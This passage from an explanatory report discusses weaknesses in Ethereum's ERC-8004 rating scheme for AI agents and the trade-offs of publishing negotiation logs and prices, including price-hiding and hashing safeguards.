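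One version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* proposal used scores from 0 to 100 and required an agent to authorise each client before the client could rate it. That rule would have stopped strangers from posting ratings, but an agent could have refused to authorise clients who were likely to complain. In the deployed version, anyone except an agent's owner and operators can rate the agent, but an owner can get round this ban by opening another account.

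The scores are also hard to compare. Some people rate agents out of 5 and others out of 100, all under the label "review". An average of 4 could therefore be very good or terrible, and in either case it wouldn't measure what share of the surplus an agent secures. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that the reputation system puts no limit on what the buyer risks, so a buyer's agent that pays sellers based on such a score could lose any amount.

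Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median instead of the mean, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring evidence of a real interaction. The median would help a lot, because someone would have to fake about half of an agent's ratings to control it. Requiring proof of payment as that evidence would be risky for negotiation agents, because a negotiation that ends without a deal involves no payment, so nobody could rate it. Requiring reviewers to put down a deposit, which they lose if they cheat, could also deter fake ratings, but, like Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, it would discourage honest clients with little at stake.

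Even an honest rating may describe a different agent from the one now using the name. Singh notes that an owner can sell a registered identity together with its reputation, and that last month's ratings may not apply after a model update. The registry doesn't require the description to name the model or its instructions, so a registered identity doesn't identify a specific configuration.

### Open records and confidential prices

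If vendors published their full logs, anyone could check the count, apply a different definition of success or look for groups of principals who got bad deals. This matters most for people who have made too few deals to tell that their agent is weaker than the other side's.

The logs also contain information that both sides have good reason to hide. A seller could use them to learn the habits of a buyer's agent before dealing with it. A supplier who gave one customer a discount won't want every other customer to ask for it.

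Publishing prices can even hurt buyers as a group. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to increase competition. Svend Albæk and colleagues found that average prices rose 15% to 20% within a year, probably because firms competed less once they could see their rivals' prices.

A vendor can avoid most of these problems by publishing its definitions, the number of cases at every stage and the results for each large group, and by letting an auditor read the logs in confidence. Groups have to be large enough to protect their members, because an average for one supplier reveals that supplier's price. A regulator investigating possible harm may still need to see individual negotiations.

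Publishing only the hash of each log entry keeps the text private, but a short entry may be easy to guess. If an entry contains only a whole-dollar price from $60 to $100, anyone can hash all 41 possible prices and see which one matches. Adding a long secret random number to the entry before hashing prevents this. Vendors should be especially careful with blockchains, where a client can mark a rating as withdrawn but nobody can delete it, so a price limit published there by mistake stays public.
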